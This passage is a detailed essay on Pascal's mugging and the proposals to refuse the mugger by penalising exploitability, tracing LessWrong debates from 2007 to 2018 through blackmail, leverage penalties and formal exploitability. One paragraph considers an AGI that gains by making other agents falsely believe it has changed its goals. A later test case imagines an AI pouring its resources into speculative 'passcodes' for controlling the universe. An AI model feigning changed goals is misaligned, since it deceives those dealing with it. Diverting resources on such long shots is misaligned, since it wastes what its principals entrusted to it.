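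In a comment dated 19 January 2019, a reader called artifax defended functional decision theory. Artifax argued that if the blackmailer never makes a mistake, the victim in Schwarz's story can't exist, because the blackmailer would not have threatened someone who was going to refuse. If the blackmailer does make mistakes, refusing still turns out better more often than it turns out worse, so refusers do better overall. Schwarz answered two days later that his cases allowed for mistakes. He agreed that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he didn't think a population average was the right test. He preferred to compare how well each theory does across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

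In May 2020 a commenter relayed another defence to Schwarz, that the person facing the threat can't assume he is real. He might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, in which case his refusal stops her from threatening the real person. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its answer from premises both accept. His case still matters for the mugging because it separates two reasons for refusing that are easy to confuse, disbelieving the threat and having a policy of refusing threats. Almost everyone feels that Pascal should keep his wallet, but that is because the mugger is almost certainly lying. Schwarz's blackmailer isn't lying, and many people who would refuse the mugger would give her the dollar. So the feeling that Pascal should refuse the mugger is no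 evidence for a general policy of refusing threats.

### From blackmail to the mugging

Bostrom's mugger offers a reward and makes no threat, so Pascal has no reason to refuse as a deterrent. By his own figures, he loses an expected 99 days of happiness each time he refuses, and this is still true if he judges the policy instead of the act.

A mugger's foresight can even count in favour of paying. In a puzzle that Schwarz discusses, a demon shows people two transparent boxes. The left box always contains a thousand dollars. The right box contains a million if she has predicted that the person will take only that box, and is empty if she has predicted that he will take both. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the right box, because people disposed to do so usually find a million in it. An honest Operator of the Seventh Dimension might likewise appear only to people he expects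 to trust him. If so, the reasoning that supports refusing a blackmailer would also support Pascal's being disposed to hand over his wallet.

Yudkowsky's mugger does make a threat, so deterrence is at least possible. In the running example, he threatens 10^50 lives and the victim gives him one chance in 10^20 of being honest. Suppose that this is the chance for someone known to pay, and that a reputation for refusing would keep away all but a fraction s of the honest threateners. For each mugger that the payer would meet, the refuser's expected loss is

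10^-20 × s × 10^50 = s × 10^30 lives

Someone who pays the mugger gives up the 0.001 lives that the five dollars could have saved. Refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one honest threatener in 10^33 would ignore the refuser's reputation. If one in a trillion did, the expected loss would be 10^18 lives. Deterrence works against ordinary blackmailers because it only has to succeed most of the time, but here it would have to be close to perfect, and the mugger could always raise the required success rate by threatening more lives.

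The threateners who matter here are those who would threaten a refuser anyway but would spare their hostages if he paid. One might not bother to find out about his victims, and another might have sworn to threaten everyone he met. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that the most likely explanation for a real mugging was that somebody was testing whether the inhabitants of our simulation calculate expected utility correctly, and would switch it off if they didn't. Such a tester doesn't want the five dollars, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't deter him. These stories are all wildly improbable, but the victim could safely ignore them only if their combined probability, even assuming the threatener is honest, were less than one in 10^33.

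Liars are much easier to deter than honest threateners, but a refuser has little to fear from liars because nobody dies when he turns one away. Deterring them saves him some time. He only needs to deter the honest threateners, and his policy would not affect some of them. The blackmail comparison obscures this because Schwarz's blackmailer really does have the secret.

A policy of refusing threats also requires deciding what counts as a threat. Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define, since a barista also refuses to hand over a latte unless the customer pays $3.95. A useful test is whether the victim would have been safer if everyone had known that he would refuse. By that test, a stranger who asks for five dollars to stop a disaster he did not cause isn't making a threat, because the disaster would happen whatever the victim's reputation. A mugger whose threat has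 failed can therefore return with this story and the same 10^50 lives at stake, and the policy won't apply.

Some hypotheses are about the agent's policy itself. Schwarz asks what would happen if someone punished agents for using functional decision theory, by giving them only bad options and everybody else good ones. Artifax replied that this was no objection, because no decision theory could protect an agent from being punished for its decision theory. That is a fair reply to Schwarz, but an agent with unbounded utility can't dismiss the possibility as unfair, because 10^50 lives may depend on it. As many may depend on the opposite possibility, that someone punishes agents for paying. De Blanc's second theorem, on agents that choose whole policies, also applies here. If the expected utility of every policy is undefined, an agent that evaluates policies instead of acts has no expected utilities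 to compare.

### Liars and the value of the mugger's word

A reputation for paying also attracts liars, so a stranger's claim to have magic powers is weaker evidence than it would be if nobody could gain by making it. On this view, the victim can calculate the expected utility of a single payment in the usual way, without needing to deter anyone, as long as he considers why the stranger might be making the claim.

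Suppose that the victim's credence in an honest mugger starts at 10^-20, and that his reputation then attracts ten billion liars for every liar who would have come anyway. The honest muggers are no more numerous than before. The chance that any particular mugger is honest falls by a factor of ten billion, from 10^-20 to 10^-30. The expected value of paying is now

10^-30 × 10^50 = 10^20 lives

This is still vastly more than 0.001 lives. Refusing would be justified only if the number of liars grew by a factor of more than 10^33. If eight billion people each told the lie once a second for a hundred years, they would tell it about 2.5 × 10^19 times. Even if the number of lies grew by that factor, the victim's credence would be about 4 × 10^-40, and paying would have an expected value of about 40 billion lives.

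The number in the threat is also evidence. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* noted that the simplicity that favours 3^^^^3 under the Solomonoff prior also makes it a natural choice for a philosopher trying to get money with a hoax. An agent that knows anything about people should therefore raise its probability both that the mugger is a real torturer and that he is a hoaxer. If the expected utility of paying was still high after everything was taken into account, the commenter thought the agent should pay.

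Whether more liars mean weaker evidence depends on how they choose what to say. If every liar names the largest number he can think of, large claims become especially suspect. But a liar's choice of words can't lower the victim's credence by a factor greater than the ratio of liars to honest muggers, and 3^^^^3, though short to write, exceeds any ratio that a population of human liars could produce. The liars also don't reduce the harm that a rare honest mugger could do. They make it more expensive to pay everyone who might be honest, which is why the debate of 2013 to 2018 turned to comparing a payer's total losses with the possible gain.

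Another argument in the 2007 thread is that a victim who gives his money to a liar may have none left when an honest mugger arrives, perhaps with even more lives at stake. One commenter imagined telling the mugger that he had to keep his money for a second mugger, who might threaten a number with one more arrow in it. This potential loss grows with the size of the threats, unlike the value of five dollars in ordinary lives saved, so it can justify refusing a payment that the usual calculation favours.

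A victim who accepts the mugger's reasoning should save his money for the most credible or most menacing stranger he is ever likely to meet, and then hand it over. Until then, he should spend no more on food and rent than he needs to stay alive and solvent. When someone raised the idea of keeping the five dollars for another mugger, a reply in the thread pointed out that a person who organises his life around Pascal's mugging can hardly be said to disagree with it.

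### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz thinks that an agent can get the benefits of refusing blackmail without a new decision theory. If the target is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit, causal decision theory recommends refusing. Blackmailers will avoid him just as they avoid someone who follows functional decision theory. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such motives because they help in these situations.

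An artificial agent might give itself such a motive. Miller and colleagues consider an artificial general intelligence that can rewrite its own utility function. They expect it to keep its goals in most circumstances, because an agent that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce. But it might change its utility function if that would lead other agents to treat it better. For example, it could publicly adopt a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers who believed in the change would leave it alone.

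Miller and colleagues briefly extend the idea to Pascal's mugging. In their example, an AGI's only goal is to make paperclips. Someone tells it that he controls an infinitely large universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. A credence of 10^-12 in this threat would be enough to make the AGI give in. They suggest that the AGI might therefore want to change its utility function so that giving in no longer maximised its utility. They don't specify the new function or calculate whether the change would be worth making.

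By their own account, the AGI should change its utility function only if it expects the change to do better by its current function, which favours paying. In the running example, it would weigh the five dollars saved by immunity against the harm from any honest threateners who might come anyway and be refused. It would reject immunity unless fewer than one in 10^33 honest threateners would still come. It would have even less reason to make itself immune to offers like Bostrom's, since there would be no harm for the change to deter.

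Miller and colleagues note that an agent gains most if others wrongly believe that it has changed its goals, because it gets the better treatment and keeps its original goals. In the mugging, an AGI that only appeared immune would deter the threateners who cared about its policy, and could still pay the ones who came anyway. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to anticipate this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as code they can inspect. An AGI might then have to actually make the change to get any deterrence, and would again have to weigh that deterrence against the threats it could no longer pay to avert.

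An aversion to giving in would also not protect the AGI from payoff hypotheses it thought of itself. If it concluded that moving one atom had a tiny chance of creating 10^50 paperclips, moving the atom would not be giving in to anybody, and no one would be watching to see what the AGI did. The AGI could protect itself by capping its utility. But its present utility function is unbounded, so it would count the enormous numbers of paperclips its future self might pass up as a reason not to make the change.

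## 2013 to 2018: avoiding exploitation as the reason not to pay, proposed and withdrawn

A reputation for refusing reduces the number of muggers, but it hardly changes the expected value of paying the ones who still come. In May 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* and looked for the mistake in the probability instead, developing an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. The debate over his proposal led other writers on LessWrong to suggest that avoiding exploitation was the real reason not to pay.

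### The leverage penalty

Suppose that one person in a universe of N people decides whether all the others live. Someone picked at random has one chance in N of being that person. Hanson therefore suggested dividing by N the prior probability of any hypothesis on which you are that person, which Yudkowsky called a leverage penalty. Yudkowsky allowed for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome, and for up to ten such outcomes settling a person's fate. This makes the limit 100/N instead of 1/N, but the difference doesn't matter when N is as large as it is in Pascal's mugging.

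He then combined the penalty with the Solomonoff prior's penalty for complexity. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a hypothesis, and N is the number of people it says you can affect, its prior probability is roughly

2^-K × 1/N

Multiplying this by the N lives at stake gives 2^-K lives, so the size of the claim cancels out. In the running example, adding a leverage penalty lowers the victim's credence from 10^-20 to 10^-70. Paying is then worth 10^-70 × 10^50, or 10^-20 lives, far less than the 0.001 lives that five dollars can save. If the mugger raises his claim to 10^99 lives, paying is still worth 10^-20 lives at most. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* explains, he can no longer make his offer attractive by threatening more people.

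Gwern had wanted credence to fall in exact proportion to the size of the claim. Hanson's argument gives a reason for this beyond wanting to avoid paying, because it concerns how many people could be in the position the mugger describes. It also applies when there is no mugger, so an agent that comes up with its own way to save 10^50 people must also divide its credence by 10^50.

Yudkowsky's formula needed both the leverage penalty and the factor of 2^-K. An agent with only the leverage penalty might give the mugger's claim a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3. It would then expect to save one life for five dollars, which is worth paying. Hypotheses about 3^^^3 + 1 people, 3^^^3 + 2 people, and so on would each add another expected life saved, so the sum would diverge. The factor of 2^-K shrinks these contributions enough for the sum to converge.

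A reader asked whether the leverage penalty was necessary, since probabilities have to sum to 1. If every number N of people above some point had a probability of at least 1/N, the total would be infinite. This is true, but it only limits the probabilities of large numbers taken together, and the mugger needs only one large number with a relatively high probability. A prior can give 3^^^3 people a probability of 2^-200 and still sum to 1 by giving almost nothing to the countless nearby numbers that have no short description.

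Other readers noticed that Hanson's argument depends on counting people. It works because the people at stake, unlike paperclips, could themselves have been the ones deciding. Yudkowsky responded by counting every point in the network of causes and effects instead of every person. But one commenter imagined a mugger who offers a single moment of pleasure, 3^^^3 times more intense than an ordinary good experience. That offer involves only one person and one moment, so there seems to be no large number of people or points to penalise.

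### Could any evidence persuade the agent?

Yudkowsky himself raised the most serious objection. In his story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives for five dollars, and the victim refuses, citing the leverage penalty. The stranger then tears open the sky and shows himself at a console with a button that will save everyone. People in the next street are screaming. The victim still refuses, because no evidence that could reach a human brain would be strong enough to overcome the penalty.

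Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis, so a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits to overcome. Yudkowsky estimated, very generously, that a century of human sensory experience could provide odds of at most 10^(10^26) to 1. Long before the evidence reached that strength, it would be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience. Yudkowsky called a victim with such a prior a Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

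The same problem arises without magic. A few days later, the Muggle's colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The Muggle rejects them because, if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Present-day humans would then be able to affect all of those people, and the prior probability of that is about one in a googolplex.

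Evidence can overcome the penalty more easily when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that the 10^11 humans who have lived so far are responsible for whether it does. He put the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and he estimated that the eyes send the brain a megabit every second. Evidence could also make the 10^50 lives in the running example credible, since a claim with a probability of 10^-70 needs about 233 bits to reach even odds.

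Yudkowsky then found that an agent with a leverage penalty might behave better than the Muggle. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he is lying. The agent raises its credence from 1/N to a billion divided by N and multiplies this by N lives. It pays, because it expects to save a billion lives for five dollars. That expected value would be the same if the stranger had named a larger number, so the agent's response depends entirely on the strength of the evidence.

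He thought this was "a bit suspicious", since the agent pays while remaining almost certain that it will do no good. If he saw the sky tear open, he would question his prior, because someone who gives a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then sees strong evidence for it should suspect that the original figure was a mistake. But he would do this only if the sky really opened, so the mugger can't get his money by asking him to imagine it.

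Yudkowsky admitted that this was logically incoherent, but defended it on the grounds that nobody has unlimited computing power. A person may give a theorem a probability of 50% and then raise it to 91% after someone shows them an intermediate step. The axioms implied that step all along, so a perfect reasoner would not have needed to change its probability. He offered the combined penalties as his best idea so far for how an AI's prior could give finite expected utilities, and said the problem was still wide open.

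### Mennen's reply

Alex Mennen's *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* (2017) argues that Yudkowsky was trying to protect an assumption he should have given up. This assumption, which Mennen calls the linear utility hypothesis, is that the value of a life doesn't depend on what else exists, so n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one.

He tests this with a choice that involves no tiny probabilities. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has an expected value of 10^101 lives, ten times that of the safe option. Mennen thinks almost everyone would call the gamble crazy. He concludes that human utility functions are bounded and that this is why people refuse the mugger.

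He objects that nobody really has credences as low as the leverage penalty requires. Suppose the sky has opened and the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth about the 3^^^3 lives, some other surprising claim X is also true. You can later bet on X with a third party. Most people would think they had learned something about X and would take the bet at good enough odds. Someone whose credence in the mugger was still a billion divided by 3^^^3 would have learned nothing useful about X, because the mugger's word would be worthless to them.

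If a person would take the mugger seriously after seeing the torn sky, they are also committed to a much higher credence beforehand. By the rules of probability,

P(honest) ≥ P(torn sky) × P(honest, given torn sky)

Mennen puts the chance of ever seeing such evidence at about 10^-12, and the credence it would justify at one in 1,000. Multiplying these shows that the credence before any evidence must be at least 10^-15. In the running example, paying is then worth an expected 10^35 lives even without such evidence, so an agent that the evidence could persuade later can already be mugged now.

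Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and answered that he would revise his prior only for evidence he had seen. Mennen replies that this misuses the comparison with the theorem, because a mathematician who thinks of the intermediate step changes her mind at once, without waiting to observe anything. Somebody who has imagined the torn sky and worked out how they would respond has likewise done the computation, so they can no longer cite limited computing power as a reason to wait for the evidence.

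One reader of Mennen's post suggested resisting on the grounds that the torn sky would show that the stranger was very powerful, but would be no more likely if he could affect 3^^^3 people than if he could affect only 10^100. This is a good reason to doubt that the evidence supports the full claim, but it doesn't justify a credence as low as 1/3^^^3. The stranger has said that he can affect that many people and has just done other things that seemed impossible, so the chance that he is right about this too can hardly be that small.

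### "Pascal's Muggle Pays"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded on 16 December 2017 with *Pascal's Muggle Pays*. He wanted to keep utility unbounded, or at least allow an enormous bound, partly because he thought the question mattered for artificial intelligence. But he agreed that the leverage penalty was "a crude hack". He thought people had treated the utility function as fixed, and so had adjusted the probabilities until they got the right answer.

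He begins with his own reactions. He wouldn't pay the stranger in the alley, although he thinks the chance that the stranger is a "Matrix Lord" is much higher than five in a googolplex. After the sky opens, he would pay, and he thinks everyone else would too. Yet he would still believe that the stranger probably wasn't a Matrix Lord, and that he himself was probably dreaming, hypnotised or insane. So it doesn't seem to him that a change in the probability explains the change in his decision.

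He argues that tearing open the sky changes who could profit from a lie. Anyone can claim to have magic powers, and a person who pays for such claims gives everyone else a reason to make them. But tearing open the sky costs more than five dollars, and somebody who can do it has easier ways of getting money, so paying that person creates no opportunity for liars.

Mowshowitz turns this into a decision procedure using the family of theories that includes functional decision theory. The agent should consider everything that depends on its way of deciding, including how often people try to rob it. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets to someone with a gun, and they would carry bananas if people did the same for someone with a banana. The agent should therefore treat 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 alike when its only reason for believing either number is that somebody said it. Mowshowitz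 writes that avoiding this kind of manipulation is "way more important than the chance of meeting a Matrix Lord".

Mowshowitz then separates two ideas that he thinks the leverage penalty had combined. The first is a rule against rewarding people for naming larger numbers. Donors should care much more if a charity can show that it will save 20,000 birds and not 2,000, but not if the person designing its pamphlet picked the number. The rule also covers self-deception, because people who get excited about large numbers give themselves a reason to produce them. The second idea is that opportunities to have an enormous effect usually turn out to be less than they seem, so an agent should discount them by the ordinary rules of evidence. He doesn't say by how much, but he adds that a larger calculated impact should still make an opportunity more exciting.

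This is an exploitability penalty in the sense used here. It explains why most people seem to care whether a claim is easy to make, which is hard to explain with the leverage penalty. But the explanation depends on the statement that being manipulated matters more than the chance that the mugger is honest, and Mowshowitz gives no calculation to support it.

### The objection in the comments

A commenter under the post questioned this. Mowshowitz's reasons for refusing all concerned the real world, where liars take people's money. Without a leverage penalty, even a tiny probability of a googolplex of lives vastly outweighs anything that happens in the real world, so the harm done by an unlimited supply of liars is too small to affect the decision.

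Another commenter doubted that the liars would come. He said he could publish a post announcing that he would pay Pascal's mugger and still wouldn't expect anyone to try it, because few people would go to that much trouble for five dollars. (Mowshowitz put the chance that somebody would try it on him within a year, for fun, at one in ten or more.) The same commenter pointed out that an agent worried about liars has better options than refusing everyone, such as paying until the demands become too large or too frequent. And if the agent really valued 3^^^3 people 3^^^3 times as much as one person, it would keep paying the liars anyway, and would do whatever it could to get more money for them when its own ran out.

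The suggestion of a limit undermines the argument for never paying, because even a strong wish to avoid exploitation gives the agent a reason only to limit what it pays. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay five dollars to one mugger in its lifetime and refuse all the rest. Exploiters can never take more than five dollars from it, and if other people know the policy, they have little reason to approach the agent once it has paid. In the running example, that single payment is still worth 10^30 expected lives.

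In one of several replies, Mowshowitz said that before he meets a mugger, he assigns honest muggers so little probability that they hardly affect his choice of policy. Hearing the mugger's claim would raise his credence enormously, but he would keep the policy he had already chosen. This seems to bring back the leverage penalty, which he set out to replace. If his earlier credence is around one in 3^^^^3, as he suggests, the penalty has already made the mugger's offer worthless, and the danger of exploitation adds no further reason to refuse. If his earlier credence is higher than that, honest muggers dominate the choice of policy.

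His more interesting reply was that his reasons also applied outside the real world. He argued that other agents reason as he does, including some on the worlds the mugger claims to control and perhaps the Matrix Lords themselves. If the Matrix Lords' ancestors had spent their time tricking one another with stories like this, they might never have built the Matrix. A policy of paying would lose to liars in all of these places, so the losses could be as vast as the gains.

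Mennen had meanwhile encountered the same idea as an objection to his own argument. His original post included a case meant to defeat the leverage penalty, in which there are 3^^^3 copies of you. A disguised Matrix Lord approaches one copy and kills the others if it refuses to pay. Since you are choosing a policy for every copy, it doesn't matter how unlikely he is to approach any particular one. A reader objected that liars might approach a fixed fraction of the copies, and Mennen agreed that this was a problem. He returned to the problem in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*.

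Suppose there are M = 3^^^3 copies of you, no Matrix Lords, and one liar for every ten billion copies. A policy of paying then wastes M × 10^-10 payments. At 0.001 lives per payment, it loses M × 10^-13 lives, compared with the M lives at stake if the Matrix Lord exists. Refusing is the better policy if the world of liars is more than 10^13 times as probable as the world with the Matrix Lord, which it may well be.

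But there might also be M^2 copies, M of whom meet a real Matrix Lord with power over M others. That puts M^2 lives at stake and favours paying again. A world with M^2 copies and only liars favours refusing, a world with M^3 copies and more Matrix Lords favours paying, and so on. Mennen compares this with asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1, where the answer depends on where you stop. He therefore withdraws his earlier assumption that an agent with linear utility ought to pay, because such an agent has no well-defined preference either way.

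His result also undermines Mowshowitz's reply. Counting the losses of correlated agents elsewhere does remove the limit on how much an agent can lose to exploitation, but it does so by introducing hypotheses about ever larger populations. The expected utilities of the two policies then fail to converge, much as they failed to for de Blanc's agent, so refusing gains no advantage.

### July 2018

The idea that avoiding exploitation was the reason to refuse reappeared seven months later, on 11 July 2018, when a LessWrong user called Rupert published *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug me*. He was attending a summer programme on AI safety, and all the participants had to write a blog post that day.

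Rupert recalls telling someone at a workshop that the philosopher Amanda Askell takes Pascal's wager seriously, since an outcome of infinite value deserves attention if its probability isn't infinitesimal. The other person answered, "Oh, but that's very Goodhartable." The word comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Rupert took the remark to mean that anyone who accepts this reasoning can be steered by agents who don't share their values, and he suspected that this is why paying the mugger seems unreasonable.

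He saw a possible connection with logical inductors, whose probabilities efficient betting strategies cannot exploit without limit. He suggested only that researchers might be able to define a similar property for an AI's decisions, not that logical induction solved the mugging. His tentative rule was that an AI should look at the form of an argument before acting on it. If a habit of accepting arguments of that form would leave the AI open to exploitation, it should "invest more computing time before actually taking the action", even if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit it. Rupert speculated that natural selection had given people a similar instinct, which makes them suspicious of the mugger's argument before they can say what is wrong with it.

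Rohin Shah covered the post on 16 July in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly summary of research on making AI systems do what people want. He called non-exploitability "my preferred resolution to Pascal's mugging", but suspected it had a fatal flaw he hadn't noticed, because it seemed so obvious and he had seen so little discussion of it. There had been discussion, as LessWrong's list of posts on *Pascal's Mugging* shows 17 comments under Mowshowitz's post, though none under Rupert's.

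Mennen pointed Shah to Mowshowitz's post. Shah had read it before, but not the comments that argued against it. In the next issue, a week later, he summarised their argument that even continual exploitation in the real world isn't bad enough to cancel the enormous gain in the unlikely world where the mugger is telling the truth. "I'm convinced," he wrote, and added that non-exploitability does not save anyone from the mugging. He gave his current opinion on the problem as a drawing of a shrug.

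### Why the losses are too small

The argument that changed Shah's mind needs only one new quantity. Write L for the most that exploiters could ever take from the agent. A policy of paying costs at most L, and it gains V with probability p if the mugger is honest. It is therefore better than refusing whenever

p × V > L

This has the same form as the inequality for a single payment, with L in place of the five dollars. L is limited by what the agent owns, but the mugger can make V as large as he likes.

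Even a generous estimate of L makes no difference. Suppose the agent controls everything humanity owns, and losing it all would be as bad as 10^10 deaths, which is more than the number of people alive. The many liars considered earlier reduced the expected value of paying to 10^20 lives, but that is still ten billion times what the agent stands to lose.

In the running example, a victim with a credence of 10^-20 would hand over five dollars for any claim above 10^17 lives. If paying were certain to ruin all of humanity, the mugger would have to claim more than 10^30 lives. The harm from exploiters therefore adds at most 13 zeros to the number he must claim.

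Exploitability matters much more in ordinary fraud, where the promised gain is limited too. Suppose a stranger offers a million dollars next week for five dollars today, and his victim thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that he is honest. The expected return is 10 dollars, so paying looks worthwhile. But if a reputation for paying attracts nine extra liars for each one who would have come anyway, the chance that any given stranger is honest falls to about one in a million. The expected return is then only one dollar, so the victim should refuse. The exploitation argument gives the right answer with realistic numbers like these, which may be why it seems obviously correct when the stakes are larger.

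One could object that ruin would destroy more than 10^10 lives, because it would also destroy humanity's future. If that future would contain 10^40 people, L is 10^40, and the mugger whose promise is given a credence of 10^-20 has to claim more than 10^60 lives. Any fixed estimate of the future only raises the number he has to claim.

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion proposed a more ambitious version of the objection. If a mugger can get five dollars by naming a large enough number, he can get a house, or a lifetime of obedience, by naming a larger one. An agent that gives up control of its decisions may then make the wrong choice when the stakes really are enormous, and if its utility is unbounded, there is no limit to how much it could lose. Someone replied that the commenter's examples, such as launching missiles that would kill billions, were still far too small, and that he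 would have to include the small chance of a later decision about 3^^^^3 lives to make them large enough.

### Keeping the wallet for something better

A different defence of refusing is that the money might have a vast expected value if the agent spent it on something else. One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* thought the real reason not to pay was that five dollars was more likely to produce 3^^^3 units of utility if given to a charity that reduces existential risk. The known universe presumably couldn't hold that much utility, but there was some chance that our descendants would find a way around its limits. Another reader considered walking past the mugger and giving a cent to the next beggar in the hope of saving 3^^^3 people. The mugger wanted 500 times as much money, and the reader didn't think the mugger was 500 times as likely as the beggar to be able to save them.

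These replies avoid the limit on L because they put another payoff hypothesis on the other side of the inequality. Suppose five dollars given to the charity has a 10^-18 chance of saving 10^50 lives. The expected value of the donation is then 10^32 lives, a hundred times that of giving the money to the mugger, so the agent should refuse him. If the charity's chance is 10^-22, the donation's expected value is only 10^28 lives, and the agent should pay the mugger.

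In both cases the agent is choosing the better of two long shots, and whether the mugger is trying to exploit it matters only as evidence about his honesty. The agent would make the same calculation for a lottery ticket with the same odds. It also can't keep its money for ordinary purposes, because it has to give everything it can spare to whichever long shot has the highest expected value. If the mugger raises his claim to 10^53 lives and its probability stays the same, paying him again has a higher expected value than giving to the charity.

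The agent could answer that the charity might also save 10^53 lives, or 3^^^3. But then it again faces sums that don't converge, unless the remote rewards for paying and for refusing match, as Hiller and Hasan claim. If they do match, the agent can again refuse without appealing to exploitation.

### What kind of penalty could work?

The capped-loss argument defeats a penalty based on how much exploiters are likely to take. Other penalties differ from this one most when there is no mugger. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* described a test case in which an AI wonders whether some sequence of characters would unlock a hidden control console for the universe, and must decide how long to keep uttering "strange tentative passcodes". Suppose that, as in the running example, trying them costs five dollars, here spent on computing, and has a 10^-20 chance of saving 10^50 lives, but that the AI thought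 of this by itself.

| Form of penalty | A mugger claims 10^50 lives | The AI's own passcode idea |
|---|---|---|
| A charge equal to expected losses | Pays | Tries the passcodes |
| A fixed multiple of expected losses | Pays if the claim is large enough | Tries the passcodes |
| A ban on exploitable policies | Refuses | Tries the passcodes, if the ban requires an exploiter |
| A trigger for more scrutiny | Thinks longer, then pays unless it finds an error | Thinks longer, then tries them unless it finds an error |
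| A charge that grows with the claimed payoff | Refuses | Depends on whether the charge covers unspoken claims |

A penalty equal to expected losses could be at most 10^10 lives, and subtracting this from 10^30 leaves almost exactly 10^30. Such a penalty may also count the same losses twice, because an agent that compares whole policies has already included the money it expects to lose to liars in the expected utility of paying.

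Multiplying the charge by a large constant makes the agent more cautious. To make it refuse a claim of 10^50 lives, the constant would have to be more than 10^20, even if paying meant losing everything humanity owns. The mugger could then claim 10^60 lives, and the constant would have to exceed 10^30. Constants this large would also rule out ordinary transactions, such as buying a loaf of bread. With a constant of 10^20, a one in 10^17 chance that the shopkeeper will cheat the agent out of a dollar counts as a loss of 1,000 dollars.

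An absolute ban on exploitable policies stops the mugger. The agent refuses to follow any such policy, however large the expected gain, so the mugger gets nothing by naming a larger number. The ban works by overriding expected utility, so the agent gives up 10^30 lives, by its own figures, to save five dollars.

It is hard to decide which policies to ban. Anybody who trusts a doctor, an insurer or a charity could lose money to a dishonest one, so banning every policy that the worst possible opponent could exploit would rule out most cooperation. Mowshowitz's distinction between claims that are easy to make and claims that are hard to make suggests a narrower ban, on paying in response to any claim that a liar could profit from making. This matches his reactions to the alley and the torn sky. But the narrower ban would also turn away honest people whose claims a liar could imitate.

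A penalty that grows with the claimed payoff can offset ever larger claims without banning payment outright. For example, the agent could subtract 10^-19 lives for every life the mugger says is at stake. If a claim of 10^50 lives is worth 10^30 in expectation, the penalty is 10^31, so the agent refuses, and it refuses every larger claim that it believes no more strongly. If better evidence raised its credence to 10^-10, it would pay. Mowshowitz's rule that the agent should treat 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 alike works similarly, because it limits how much a number can count when the only evidence for it is somebody's word.

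Such a penalty stops the agent from paying, but exploitation can't justify its size. A liar who says 10^50 takes the same five dollars as one who says 10^99. The agent penalises the larger claim more only because a smaller penalty wouldn't stop the agent from paying. It might as well use a leverage penalty, which at least has an independent argument for it, or put an explicit bound on its utility.

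Rupert's rule adds no penalty. In the running example, the AI would spend more time checking the argument for paying. This might well help, since it might discover that its expected utilities don't converge, or that it had overestimated the chance that the mugger was honest. But the rule gives it no reason to refuse unless the checking lowers its credence from 10^-20 to below 10^-53. Rupert also doesn't say how much checking is enough. If the AI spends a day on every story of this kind, anyone who can invent one can make it waste resources.

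### When nobody is trying to exploit the agent

The passcode idea has the same probability and payoff as the mugger's claim, but no one gains if the AI acts on it. The AI's expected losses to exploiters are therefore zero, so multiplying them by a constant adds no penalty, and a ban that applies only when there is an exploiter doesn't cover this case. An AI with any of these protections would turn the mugger away, or at least try to, and then spend its resources on passcodes.

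The AI might not even need to think of the idea independently. After refusing the mugger, it could consider whether Matrix Lords exist and whether leaving five dollars on the pavement would please one of them. This hypothesis could matter even if the mugger were untrustworthy. To prevent that, the AI would have to remember where each of its ideas came from and penalise those that began with someone who stood to gain.

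Mowshowitz's warning about self-deception covers some cases of this kind. A person who wants to feel important may exaggerate how many lives depend on their work, and can sensibly be as suspicious of their own estimates as they would be of a stranger's. Part of the person is then something like an exploiter. The warning doesn't apply to an AI that finds the passcode hypothesis by working through a list of programs, because the list has no motive to exaggerate.

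A penalty that grows with the payoff can cover these hypotheses if the agent applies it to everything it considers, but then it also penalises hypotheses that have good evidence behind them. A small contribution to asteroid tracking might be worth 100,000 expected lives because it makes a future with 10^30 lives very slightly more likely. With a penalty of 10^-19 lives for every life at stake, the agent would subtract 10^11 lives from that value and decide not to contribute.

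Rupert's rule fares better here than the charges for expected losses, because it applies to the form of an argument, whether or not anyone is exploiting the AI. In one of his own examples, which has no mugger, he hoped the rule would help to stop an AI from devoting all its computing resources to hacking the laws of physics to produce infinite utility, despite a very low probability of success. A habit of accepting such arguments would leave the AI open to manipulation, so it should examine this one more carefully even though it came up with the plan itself. If it does so and still thinks the plan has one chance in 10^20 of working, the rule requires nothing more, and the AI goes back to its expected utility calculation.

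## Formal measures of exploitability, applied to the mugging

Game theorists already had a precise definition of non-exploitability for two-player contests when Rupert suggested that researchers might define it for an AI's decisions. Programmers have used the game theorists' definition to make poker programs harder to exploit. Its success in poker depends on assumptions about the stakes that don't hold in Pascal's mugging.

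### The best opponent in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each player follows a strategy, which is the game theorist's word for a policy and may include random choices. The value of the game, v, is the average payoff that the first player can secure against even the best opponent. If u(s, t) is her average payoff when she plays strategy s against strategy t, the exploitability of s is

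ex(s) = v − min u(s, t)

where the minimum runs over every strategy t that the opponent could use.

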